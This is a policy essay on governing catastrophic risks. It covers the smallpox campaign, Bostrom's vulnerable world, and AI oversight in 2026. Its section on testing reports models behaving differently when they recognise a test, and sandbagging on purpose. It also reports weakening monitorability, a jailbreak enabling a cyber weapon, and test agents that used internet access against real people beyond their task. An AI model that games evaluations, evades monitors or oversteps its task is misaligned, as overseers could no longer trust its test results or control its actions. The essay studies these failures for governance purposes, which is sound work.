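Fisher and Sandberg accept that sensitive intervention points don't strictly need recognition or preparedness, and that resilience thinking may not need cooperation. For example, leaders who believe in top-down control could still use intervention points, but good results would depend on luck.

The exception for intervention points does little to weaken the paper's claim. A subsidy for solar panels is one tool among many, so a government's other policies can supply what it lacks. The governance space as a whole still has to meet all five conditions.

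Resilience thinking is harder to dismiss, because Fisher and Sandberg call it a serious option for governing catastrophic risks and not merely a tool. Bermuda requires houses to collect rainwater from their roofs and store it in tanks, so in an emergency each household has water whether or not its neighbours help. Some cooperation was still needed earlier, when legislators agreed on the rule. The tanks also only help people cope with a shortage, and can't prevent a danger that many countries create together, such as climate change. The exception therefore applies to recovery from some disasters, and much less to prevention.

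### Smallpox

Smallpox is a good historical test because it is the only human disease people have eradicated. It killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, well above Fisher and Sandberg's threshold for a catastrophic risk. In 1967, when WHO began an intensified campaign against it, an estimated 10 to 15 million people still caught it each year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

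The campaign originally planned to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every affected country. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, faced an outbreak without enough vaccine to do this. He and his colleagues used missionaries' radios to find cases and vaccinated the people around each one. Transmission in the region stopped within months, with fewer than half the population vaccinated. The campaign then made this method, called surveillance and containment, central to its work.

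*Recognition* is the most doubtful of the five conditions. The campaign aimed to control a virus completely, everywhere on Earth, within ten years, and missed its deadline by less than a year. WHO's own director-general had wrongly doubted that eradication was feasible. But the staff accepted that their method might be wrong and changed it, and that humility mattered more than humility about the goal.

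*Flexibility and speed* were only partly necessary. Local teams had to reach an outbreak within days, and the change of method was probably essential. Governments as a group were slow, and the intensified campaign began nine years after the Soviet Union proposed eradication in 1958. Many people died because of this delay, but eradication still succeeded because smallpox was an old disease that was no longer spreading to new continents.

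*Integrated monitoring and action* has the clearest support. In India, health workers began house-to-house searches for smallpox in 1973, and the first searches found thousands of cases that routine reports had missed. Teams then isolated the patients and vaccinated their contacts. India had its last case in May 1975.

*Cooperation and coordination* was strong but incomplete. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. But Iran concealed outbreaks in the early 1970s, and the disease spread from there to Iraq. In 1972 a returning pilgrim carried it from Iraq to Yugoslavia. The campaign could succeed despite some concealment as long as it eventually found every outbreak.

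*Resilience and preparedness* hardly contributed. The campaign kept some vaccine in reserve, but its success didn't depend on any society's ability to recover from a catastrophe. After eradication, countries stopped routine vaccination, which left younger people without immunity. Meanwhile the Soviet Union was secretly producing the virus as a weapon.

If we measure success by lives saved, smallpox looks like a counterexample to the fifth condition. Fisher and Sandberg could reply that the world was lucky nobody used the weapon, but that would change the claim. A single success without preparedness shows that preparedness isn't necessary, though going without it may still be unwise.

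Fisher and Sandberg could also object that smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. The virus had no animal host, its rash was easy to see, and one vaccination protected people for years. Eradicating it was arguably a complicated problem rather than a complex one. But their table gives pandemics all five features of a complex adaptive network, so they can't easily exclude a disease that spread around the world.

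Malaria gives some support to the idea that flexibility is necessary. In 1955, WHO launched a campaign to eradicate the disease, and in 1969 it gave up on the worldwide goal. The campaign relied on a uniform plan of spraying houses with insecticide, and mosquitoes evolved resistance. A more flexible campaign might have failed too, since there was no vaccine.

### Can anyone fail the conditions?

Whether the smallpox campaign met all five conditions depends heavily on how one interprets them. A defender of the conditions could count Foege's improvisation as recognition and the vaccine reserve as preparedness, and the campaign would then meet all five. But if defenders can reinterpret every success this way, no success could show that a condition is unnecessary.

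Richardson, Hendel-Blackford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for just and effective systemic risk governance*, take more care over this problem. They propose ten principles on behalf of the Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment, an international network of risk experts, and call principles "hypotheses, not truths". They would ask three things about each one:

1. Is it clear, meaningful and actionable?
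2. Are people following it?
3. Does following it lead to the desired results?

They also suggest stating the opposite of a principle to make its meaning clearer. The opposite of recognition is that experts can predict and control these risks. Some people believe this, so the condition rules something out. The opposite of cooperation is that each country should protect itself, which also has supporters. But almost nobody recommends the opposite of preparedness, the fifth condition. People disagree about how much to spend and on what, and the condition doesn't settle either question.

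A condition becomes testable when someone sets a standard before knowing the outcome, which Fisher and Sandberg do not do. For example, a country might meet the condition of speed only if an official can release stored vaccine within 48 hours without a vote. The Global Health Security Index was testable because its scores came out before the pandemic.

Some of the ten principles would be just as hard to fail, such as the one calling for compassion "in all actions with all stakeholders". The network tried the principles in eight pilots in 2024, on subjects including wastewater testing and food supplies in a São Paulo slum. Richardson and colleagues draw lessons mostly about using the principles, such as the value of plain language and of dialogue with the people affected. It is still unknown whether following the principles reduces risk.

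### What the five conditions leave out

Other lists show what might be missing from the five conditions. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, started with the failings of governments rather than the features of networks, and identified seven problems: anticipation, centralisation, coordination, politicisation, transparency, adaptation and accountability. Fisher and Sandberg's conditions largely omit politicisation, transparency and accountability.

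The examples come from New Zealand. In 2021 its national risk register reportedly covered 42 risks, but the government kept it secret, so outsiders couldn't check it. A series of official reports on risk had ended when the chief science adviser's term finished and the government changed.

Kreienkamp and Pegram also want transparency built into institutions, so that powerful states gain less by hoarding information. They would involve the people affected in defining the problem, and test policies in small experiments that would do little harm if they failed. They call for resistance to *capture* too, which happens when a body comes to serve the interests it is meant to control. They note that powerful groups often call for extra layers of bureaucracy because these can block a policy that would address the underlying cause.

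Some of the ten principles that Richardson and colleagues propose overlap with the five conditions. Their uncertainty principle, for instance, is close to recognition. The main additions are these:

- *Justice*: assessments and responses should respect human rights and equity, and draw on the expertise of vulnerable communities.
- *Agency*: people should be able to take part and act on what they learn about a risk.
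- *Transformation*: governance should change the arrangements that produce risks, such as the exploitation of ecosystems, and not only protect stability.

| What the five conditions omit | Who calls for it or discusses it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Kreienkamp and Pegram discuss graduated sanctions | A state ignores the rules and pays no penalty |
| Legitimacy | Kreienkamp and Pegram, through public deliberation; Richardson and colleagues, through participation | People refuse to comply |
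| Accountability | Boyd and Wilson | Nobody has to answer for a failure |
| Transparency | Boyd and Wilson; Kreienkamp and Pegram | Outsiders can't find mistakes |
| Resistance to capture | Kreienkamp and Pegram | Those who profit from a risk write the rules |
| Justice | Richardson and colleagues | The people at most risk get the least protection |

The five conditions are not sufficient. Suppose oil companies have captured a climate agency. The agency could still admit uncertainty, make decisions quickly, act on its measurements by opening shelters before heatwaves, share data with other countries and stock emergency supplies. It could do all this well and never propose cutting emissions.

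The additions must meet the same test of necessity as the original five, and the eradication of smallpox is evidence against some of them. The campaign succeeded even though vaccinators in South Asia sometimes used force on people who refused, as the historian Paul Greenough documented, and WHO had no means of punishing Iran for hiding cases. Neither full legitimacy nor strong enforcement was strictly necessary. Justice may be better understood as a goal of governance than as a means of survival, although unfairness can destroy cooperation, as when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples.

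The lists also conflict. Boyd and Wilson want one central body at a distance from politics, while Kreienkamp and Pegram prefer many centres and wide public deliberation. An official whom voters can't remove can plan beyond the next election, but is less accountable to them. Merging the lists would produce requirements that no institution could fully meet.

### Repair or replace?

Fisher and Sandberg conclude that the world needs new governance mechanisms. They quote Adriana Abdenur, an adviser to the United Nations, who wrote in 2020 that instead, strengthening the existing system would be the most effective and legitimate way to deal with unknown or little-understood risks. They call her approach "ill-conceived in principle and dangerous in practice".

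They argue that existing institutions depend on prediction and control, so strengthening them would reinforce the wrong approach. They say it would also take time and money, and might persuade people that somebody had dealt with the problem. But they give no example of a reform that made a catastrophic risk worse. The smallpox campaign is evidence for Abdenur's side, because an existing UN agency ran it. The agency did so through a new unit with its own budget and a method that staff could change.

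Starting over has its own risks. The same governments that weakened the Emergency Platform would have to agree on any replacement, and they might abandon working arrangements before they had anything better. A replacement would also have to earn its own legitimacy.

Kreienkamp and Pegram take a middle position by proposing to supplement existing institutions rather than replace them. They hope that a long series of small changes, each of which keeps the system running, could add up to a large one. Software engineers call this *refactoring*. They also report a sceptical view that people in institutions often use their foresight to protect their own positions.

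Boyd and Wilson apply a similar compromise within one country. They compared eight bodies that could do the work in New Zealand, including a ministry, the auditor-general and the prime minister's department. They preferred a new parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, because the office would have no entrenched habits but would still sit within an existing parliament. The comparison favours the commissioner, since it weighs the known faults of existing bodies against a proposed one that could meet all seven requirements "by design". They concede that a government could ignore the commissioner's advice.

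Sometimes the obstacle is the relationship between states. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) criticises an international order built on national security, collective defence and deterrence, and calls for better relations between the great powers and a move towards "common security". A new global body wouldn't bring about these changes by itself, because states that rely on threatening one another would act on the same motives within it.

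The dispute is smaller than Fisher and Sandberg make it sound. England's Environment Agency, a conventional public body, already uses a version of their favourite proposal, adaptive policy, for the Thames. The case for repairing an institution is strongest when it has a workable mandate but outdated methods, and weakest when its members benefit from its failure, as when a state hides an outbreak from a health agency that can't carry out inspections.

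### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* poses the most demanding challenge to all these lists. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

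Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the imagined history, governments couldn't remove glass, metal and batteries from the world, and they couldn't warn scientists to keep the method secret without spreading it further. A few people would be willing to destroy cities even if they died doing it, so no punishment would deter them.

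His hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing very serious crimes;
- the world can't reliably solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are involved;
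- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few want to cause destruction.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

If a dangerous technology is within everyone's reach, changing motives would help little, because a handful of people could still cause a catastrophe. Bostrom therefore argues that a general defence requires extremely effective preventive policing, and also strong global governance where states themselves have reasons to use the technology. Some dangers would need both, since a single country that refused to police its citizens could endanger everyone.

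Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious activity, and officers review what it flags. At $140 per person, it would cost about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. Such a system would take years to build, and a discovery could spread within days, so he warns that it might be too late to start building once the danger is clear.

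Policing would have to be almost perfect. He thinks more than one person in a million could plausibly be undeterrable, which is more than 8,000 people worldwide. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight would succeed. If the software also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the population, officers would have to check 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real plotter. They could clear many of them quickly, but each quick decision could miss a plotter.

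If Bostrom is right that a black ball demands almost perfect control, and Fisher and Sandberg are right that such control is impossible in a complex network, then no arrangement would be safe once the technology had been invented. Its safe governance space would be empty, and the remaining option would be to avoid or delay inventing it. Bostrom supports delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but doubts that this can work indefinitely.

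### The danger of concentrated power

A governance system strong enough to prevent these disasters could also cause one. Fisher and Sandberg's list of catastrophic risks includes genocidal totalitarianism, and they warn that a governance system can itself threaten stability. Bostrom agrees that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology captured it, there might be no rival country left to show that another way of living was possible. He argues that anyone weighing this danger against the benefits should count protection from black balls as a benefit, but he doesn't claim that the benefits are greater.

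In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) question who would speak for humanity. They fear that a global security elite would act in everyone's name while preserving existing hierarchies. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which can be distant and uncertain. Emergency measures against a threat can end when the threat does, but measures against everything that might become a threat have no obvious end. Hobson and Corry's objection is therefore stronger against permanent surveillance than against a temporary quarantine.

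Surveillance might even create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković suggests in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule drives some people to want civilisation destroyed. If a new surveillance system stopped 90% of plotters but made plotters ten times as common, the number who got through would be unchanged. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. Because this example is fictional, it can show that the effect is conceivable but not how common it is.

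Ćirković would reduce totalitarianism and map possible technologies before they are invented, so that researchers could identify the catastrophic ones, which Bostrom calls "black balls", and avoid developing them. He compares this to a mechanic knowing which parts of a car tend to fail, but mechanics learn from cars that already exist. A detailed map of dangerous inventions would also be very useful to the people Bostrom fears would use them.

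A global body with narrower powers would be less dangerous. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, so the body wouldn't need control over taxes, speech or ordinary crime. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a modest example. Its inspectors check nuclear material in most countries without governing any of them, but they depend on consent. North Korea expelled them in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The world survived that failure partly because nuclear weapons are hard to make, which wouldn't be true of a black ball.

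## Can the governance of advanced AI see risks and act in time?

Nobody can measure how dangerous an AI model is as well as nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium. The most capable general-purpose systems write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, and their abilities change much faster than laws do. These problems make the first three conditions (recognition, flexibility and speed, and integrated monitoring and action) hard to meet.

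Fisher and Sandberg left open whether the danger from AI fits their description of a complex adaptive network. In 2024, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, argued that complexity is a useful way to think about governing it. They listed five features of AI and five things that a governing institution would need in response:

| Feature of AI | What an institution would need |
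|---|---|
| Abilities jump suddenly | Elasticity, the ability to expand its work quickly after a surprise |
| AI passes between users quickly and invisibly | The capacity to track risks at several levels |
| It spreads across countries and industries | Authority that doesn't stop at national borders |
| A few companies hold most of the power and resources | Safeguards against monopoly |
| It speeds up growth in many areas | Scientific capacity that speeds up along with it |

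Elasticity is close to Fisher and Sandberg's flexibility and speed, and the second and fifth requirements are close to monitoring. Safeguards against monopoly are new. Nothing in the right-hand column matches recognition or preparedness, although LaForge and colleagues discuss uncertainty elsewhere in the paper.

The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. The computation used to train AI systems has reportedly doubled about every six months since 2010, and a public laboratory that wanted to repeat companies' experiments would have to expand its computing capacity almost as fast.

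They favour a Global AI Observatory, which Wendell Wallach and Anja Kaspersen first proposed. It would assess risks, keep a database of incidents and identify the measurements that show when a risk has become unacceptable. The observatory would help with monitoring, but somebody else would have to act on its warnings.

### The gap between machines and people

Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, used the term "time compression" for the effect of ever faster computing on the rest of the world. He concluded that computation is still far from its physical speed limits. Better algorithms might bring equally large gains, but they are hard to predict. People will not read and think faster to match, so the gap between what software can do in a minute and what a supervisor can follow will probably widen.

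In an early example from finance, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to US stock exchanges in August 2012. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $400 million.

An automatic limit would have worked much better there than a more attentive supervisor. But automatic limits only help with dangers that someone has defined beforehand. For other dangers, people have to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and, if existing powers are too weak, change the law. These steps can take weeks, months and years respectively.

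### Would complexity-based rules work differently?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts many uses of AI by risk and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that such laws fail because companies adapt to the categories. In the paper's hypothetical example, a regulator requires bias audits for any "high-risk" system that makes hiring decisions. Companies respond by splitting the decision among several smaller tools and a human reviewer, each of which falls below the threshold, so they all comply while the discrimination continues.

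The arithmetic behind this worry is simple. Suppose a hiring process has three stages, and at each one women pass at 85% of the rate that men do. An auditor who checks each stage against a minimum of 80% will approve all three. Over the whole process, women succeed at

*0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61*

or 61% of the men's rate, which is well below the minimum.

Paz wants regulators to measure results across the whole system, map the incentives of everyone involved, simulate rules before adopting them and treat every rule as provisional. Measuring the overall result would catch the problem in the example. But US federal hiring guidelines have directed employers to look at the total selection process first since 1978, and the guidelines don't rely on any theory of complex systems. The AI Act also addresses part of the trick. It exempts tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they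 profile people.

The evidence for the rest of the programme is thin. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) takes its principles from research on why engineering students drop out of university. Paz argues that universities have the long records needed to test such methods, while AI regulation is too new to have them. That is a fair reason to borrow ideas from education, but AI companies, unlike students, can move their operations to another country or hire lawyers to help them redesign their products around a rule.

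Provisional rules also have a drawback he barely discusses. If officials can revise a rule whenever the system seems to have changed, companies can't tell what the rule will be next year. Whether revision counts as flexibility depends on who may revise the rule, on what evidence, and with how much notice.

### Recognition: an honest account of thin evidence

To recognise the risks of AI, governments need independent advice that includes how uncertain it is. They have a good source in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition of a regular scientific review that governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The listed countries include China but not the United States. The writers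 had full control of the content and made no policy recommendations.

Governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a useless or harmful rule, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. Four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, range from stagnation to accelerating progress. Experts also disagree about how many jobs AI will destroy and whether it will help computer attackers more than defenders.

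Some of the ignorance about advanced AI is avoidable, because companies keep private much of what they know about the data they used, what went wrong in development and how their unreleased models perform. Outsiders can rarely afford to check by repeating the work, since the cost of developing a leading model has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020.

A yearly review also goes out of date. This one covers research published before December 2025 and came out in February 2026. In April, the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, and by June the US government was writing new policy in response. Bengio's team has sensibly published shorter updates between editions before, but even those come too late to settle a dispute about a model released a week earlier.

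Recognition of risk has affected some decisions, even without proof of danger. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

AI companies also decided for themselves how much risk was acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks usually set no numerical limit on risk, unlike the rules for aviation and nuclear power. They also found that outsiders have no established process for checking these decisions before a model's release.

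### Slow laws and outdated thresholds

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, 40 months later. If training computation doubles every six months, it grows about a hundredfold in that time. ChatGPT appeared midway through the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a law designed around specific uses.

Lawmakers chose training computation as a simple way to identify the general-purpose models that deserve the most attention. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets the threshold at 10²⁶. A computation threshold is easy to check and applies before anyone has tested the model, which makes it a reasonable first filter.

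Bengio and colleagues warn that this measure may be losing its value, because developers now get large improvements by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. A rough calculation shows the problem. Training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or part of a word) in its training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data:

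*6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations*

The model's training computation is below both thresholds. Once trained, the model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. If it reasons for a million tokens instead of a thousand, it uses 1,000 times as much computation on the question and may solve much harder problems. Its legal status stays the same because its training computation hasn't changed.

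Legislators partly foresaw this. The Commission can change the European threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, this avoids reopening the whole law. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

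Companies can move faster than either. Many have adopted *if-then commitments*, under which a specified ability in a model triggers a specified precaution. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues reviewed in late 2025, OpenAI's framework called for halting further development at its highest risk level until adequate safeguards were in place. Meta's framework ruled out release at its second-highest level and required development to stop at the highest.

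A company can respond faster than any parliament could. But the company sets the threshold for acting, judges whether its own model has crossed it, and can change it, all while competitors are releasing models. The report cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

### The export order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, US President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asked companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Agencies had until 1 August to design a classified test to determine which models this should cover. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any intent to create a licence requirement.

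Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

The department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security, a legal website, called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

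It was also legally uncertain. Export law fits a model's *weights*, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. But customers use these models over the internet while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and it is far from clear that this remote use counts as an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

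The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

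The government lifted the controls on 30 June, a few days after authorising a partial return of Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic restored global access to Fable on 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

The order did well if judged only by speed and reversibility. Officials stopped the use of two models within hours and allowed it again in less than three weeks. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, a slower procedure could have been disastrous.

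But the order had little of what makes a fast response predictable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised it for having no formal testing process or agreed threshold behind it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described it as the mandatory approval system that the executive order had just disclaimed, with even less process. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the order was a safety decision or a punishment.

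On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary in name only once a competitor has lost its products overnight. The think tank often opposes Trump, but it accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps to keep the power to overturn a restriction.

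Unpredictability may also weaken monitoring. The jailbreak report reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. If reporting a flaw can take a partner's main product off the market, the next company to find one has a reason to keep quiet. Countries have a similar reason to keep quiet about outbreaks when reporting them brings travel bans.

A better rule could still let officials suspend a model at once if it met a published standard for suspension. An independent laboratory could examine the disputed facts within days, and the suspension could lapse after 21 days unless somebody renewed it, like a state of emergency in South Africa. That limit would not have shortened the June controls, which lasted 18 days.

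The government instead finished its voluntary framework in August and kept it secret (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it is unclear which models the framework covers. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials had declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

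Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it, making it a worse measure (Goodhart's law). *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praises the planned test as a way to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the threshold, the procedure for deciding and the right of appeal.

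### Europe postpones its own deadline

The European Union changed course very differently. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

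| | US export order | EU postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Time from proposal to effect | Hours after the letter | About eight months |
| Who decided | The Commerce Department | The European Parliament and member states |
| Reason | A disputed report of a jailbreak | Technical standards were late |
| Published end date | None | Two fixed dates |

The European process was far more open. Companies could read the proposal and lobby over it from November 2025 onward, but they couldn't be sure of the outcome until shortly before the old deadline. Companies that had gambled on a delay gained an advantage over those that had spent money to prepare on time. If that happens often, companies will stop taking deadlines seriously.

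The EU moved its deadlines back because preparation was behind schedule, not because of new evidence about risk. London's flood planners, by contrast, brought a deadline forward when they found that the sea was rising faster. The EU's delay was useful in one respect, since companies can't easily prove that they meet unfinished standards. But people who face automated decisions about jobs and loans will wait at least another 16 months for the rules to protect them.

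The Commission had proposed a trigger that would start the duties once the standards were ready, with the later dates as a backstop. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but won't bring the duties forward if the standards are ready early.

The delay did not change the separate duties that have applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, so it matters less for catastrophic risks than it seems.

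### What tests before release can miss

Monitoring AI starts with *evaluations*, tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Developers run most of them, but government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test some models before release.

A model that passes every test can still fail often when it is widely used. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes all *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the largest failure rate that the tests leave plausible, which is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the model could still fail in up to 0.03% of cases, or 30,000 times a day if it is used 100 million times a day.

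The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real performance the "evaluation gap", and give several reasons for it:

- Models increasingly recognise that they are in a test, and may then behave differently.
- In experiments, some models have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*.
- Testers can't anticipate every use. Some safeguards failed when researchers simply rephrased a harmful request in the past tense.
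- Similar scores can hide different behaviour. In one study, models trained to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, including unsafe medical advice, but did about as well as the originals on standard tests.

In *red-teaming*, people act as attackers. They can adapt to the model and find flaws that a fixed test would miss. The results depend heavily on who takes part and how much access they have, so a red team that finds nothing hasn't shown that the model is safe.

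Testers therefore also need to watch models while they work. A common method is to have a second AI system read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and block anything harmful. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Small declines matter because a monitor that goes from catching 99% of harmful actions to catching 90% misses ten times as many.

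The share of a model's harmful actions that a monitor catches in tests is a good candidate for a trigger. Developers could agree, for example, to limit what the model may do without human approval if that share is too low.

### Reporting incidents

Some failures become visible only after they happen, so somebody has to find and report them. For example, an AI agent might send a false tip to a police website during a test, and its developer might not notice for two months.

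The developer might have complete records of what the agent did but no quick way to find the one event that mattered. The delay would probably do little damage here, but it would be far too long if the agent had interfered with a hospital or a power grid.

Reporting laws might not help governments see risks in time. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that looks less carefully can report later. The law also defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a false tip probably wouldn't count.

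Aviation shows why minor incidents are worth collecting. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and others to report mistakes and near misses. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for accidental violations if they report them promptly. A similar system for AI would give companies more reason to report early and let outsiders see whether several developers were having the same problem.

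The AI Security Institute handled an incident of its own better than most. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people, well beyond the task. According to AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then:

1. paused its highest-risk hacking tests;
2. committed to tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs tests;
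3. made those changes, and resumed most of its testing around the end of September.

The institute monitored the system, published what had gone wrong and stated the conditions for starting again. It could do this because it was in charge of the tests, but it has much less control over what a company does with its findings.

### Who has to act on a warning?

The power to stop a model is often in different hands from the knowledge that it is dangerous:

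| Body | What it can learn | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Almost everything about its own models | Stop or limit a model, at a cost to itself |
| UK AI Security Institute | Results of its own tests | Advise companies and publish |
| US Commerce Department | Results from its testing centre, mostly through voluntary access | Impose export controls |
| European Commission | Documents and access that it can legally demand | Fine a company, or restrict or withdraw a model |

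Britain's AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. This may help it keep their cooperation, but it leaves the companies to decide whether to follow best practice.

The American arrangement puts testing and enforcement in the same department, which could speed up the response. It also makes the testers' independence more important. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the department's testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If companies suspect that politics affects the test results, they will have less reason to volunteer their models for testing.

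Courts are another possibility. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary civil, criminal and contract law already apply, so LaForge and colleagues went too far in writing that a company isn't liable when its model causes harm. But as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, victims may struggle to trace the harm to a particular decision by the developer. Lawsuits can also take years and usually follow the damage, so they are better at discouraging carelessness than at stopping a dangerous model.

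On paper, the European Commission comes closest to combining monitoring with action. Since August 2026, it has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it can both demand evidence and act on it. But those powers apply mainly to models that companies offer on the European market. The British institute warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models, and a regulator that waits for a product to go on sale may never see them.

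## Can countries coordinate on advanced AI and prepare for its failures?

A company can develop a model in one country, run it on servers in another and sell access almost everywhere, so even a regulator with full powers at home sees only part of the danger. Governments need Fisher and Sandberg's fourth condition, cooperation and coordination, to see the rest. They also need the fifth, resilience and preparedness, to handle failures that happen anyway.

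Since 2024, governments have set up several international bodies for AI:

| Body | Members | Main job | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assess the evidence | A preliminary report and some short briefs |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with companies and other groups taking part | Discuss governance | One two-day meeting |
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the European Union at its launch | Compare ways of testing models | Joint tests and some agreed testing practices |
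| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Promote beneficial, safe and fair AI | A founding agreement, signed in Shanghai in July 2026 |

The panel, the dialogue and the network can't inspect a company, order it to withdraw a model or make a government report an incident. The Cooperation Organization is too new to judge.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

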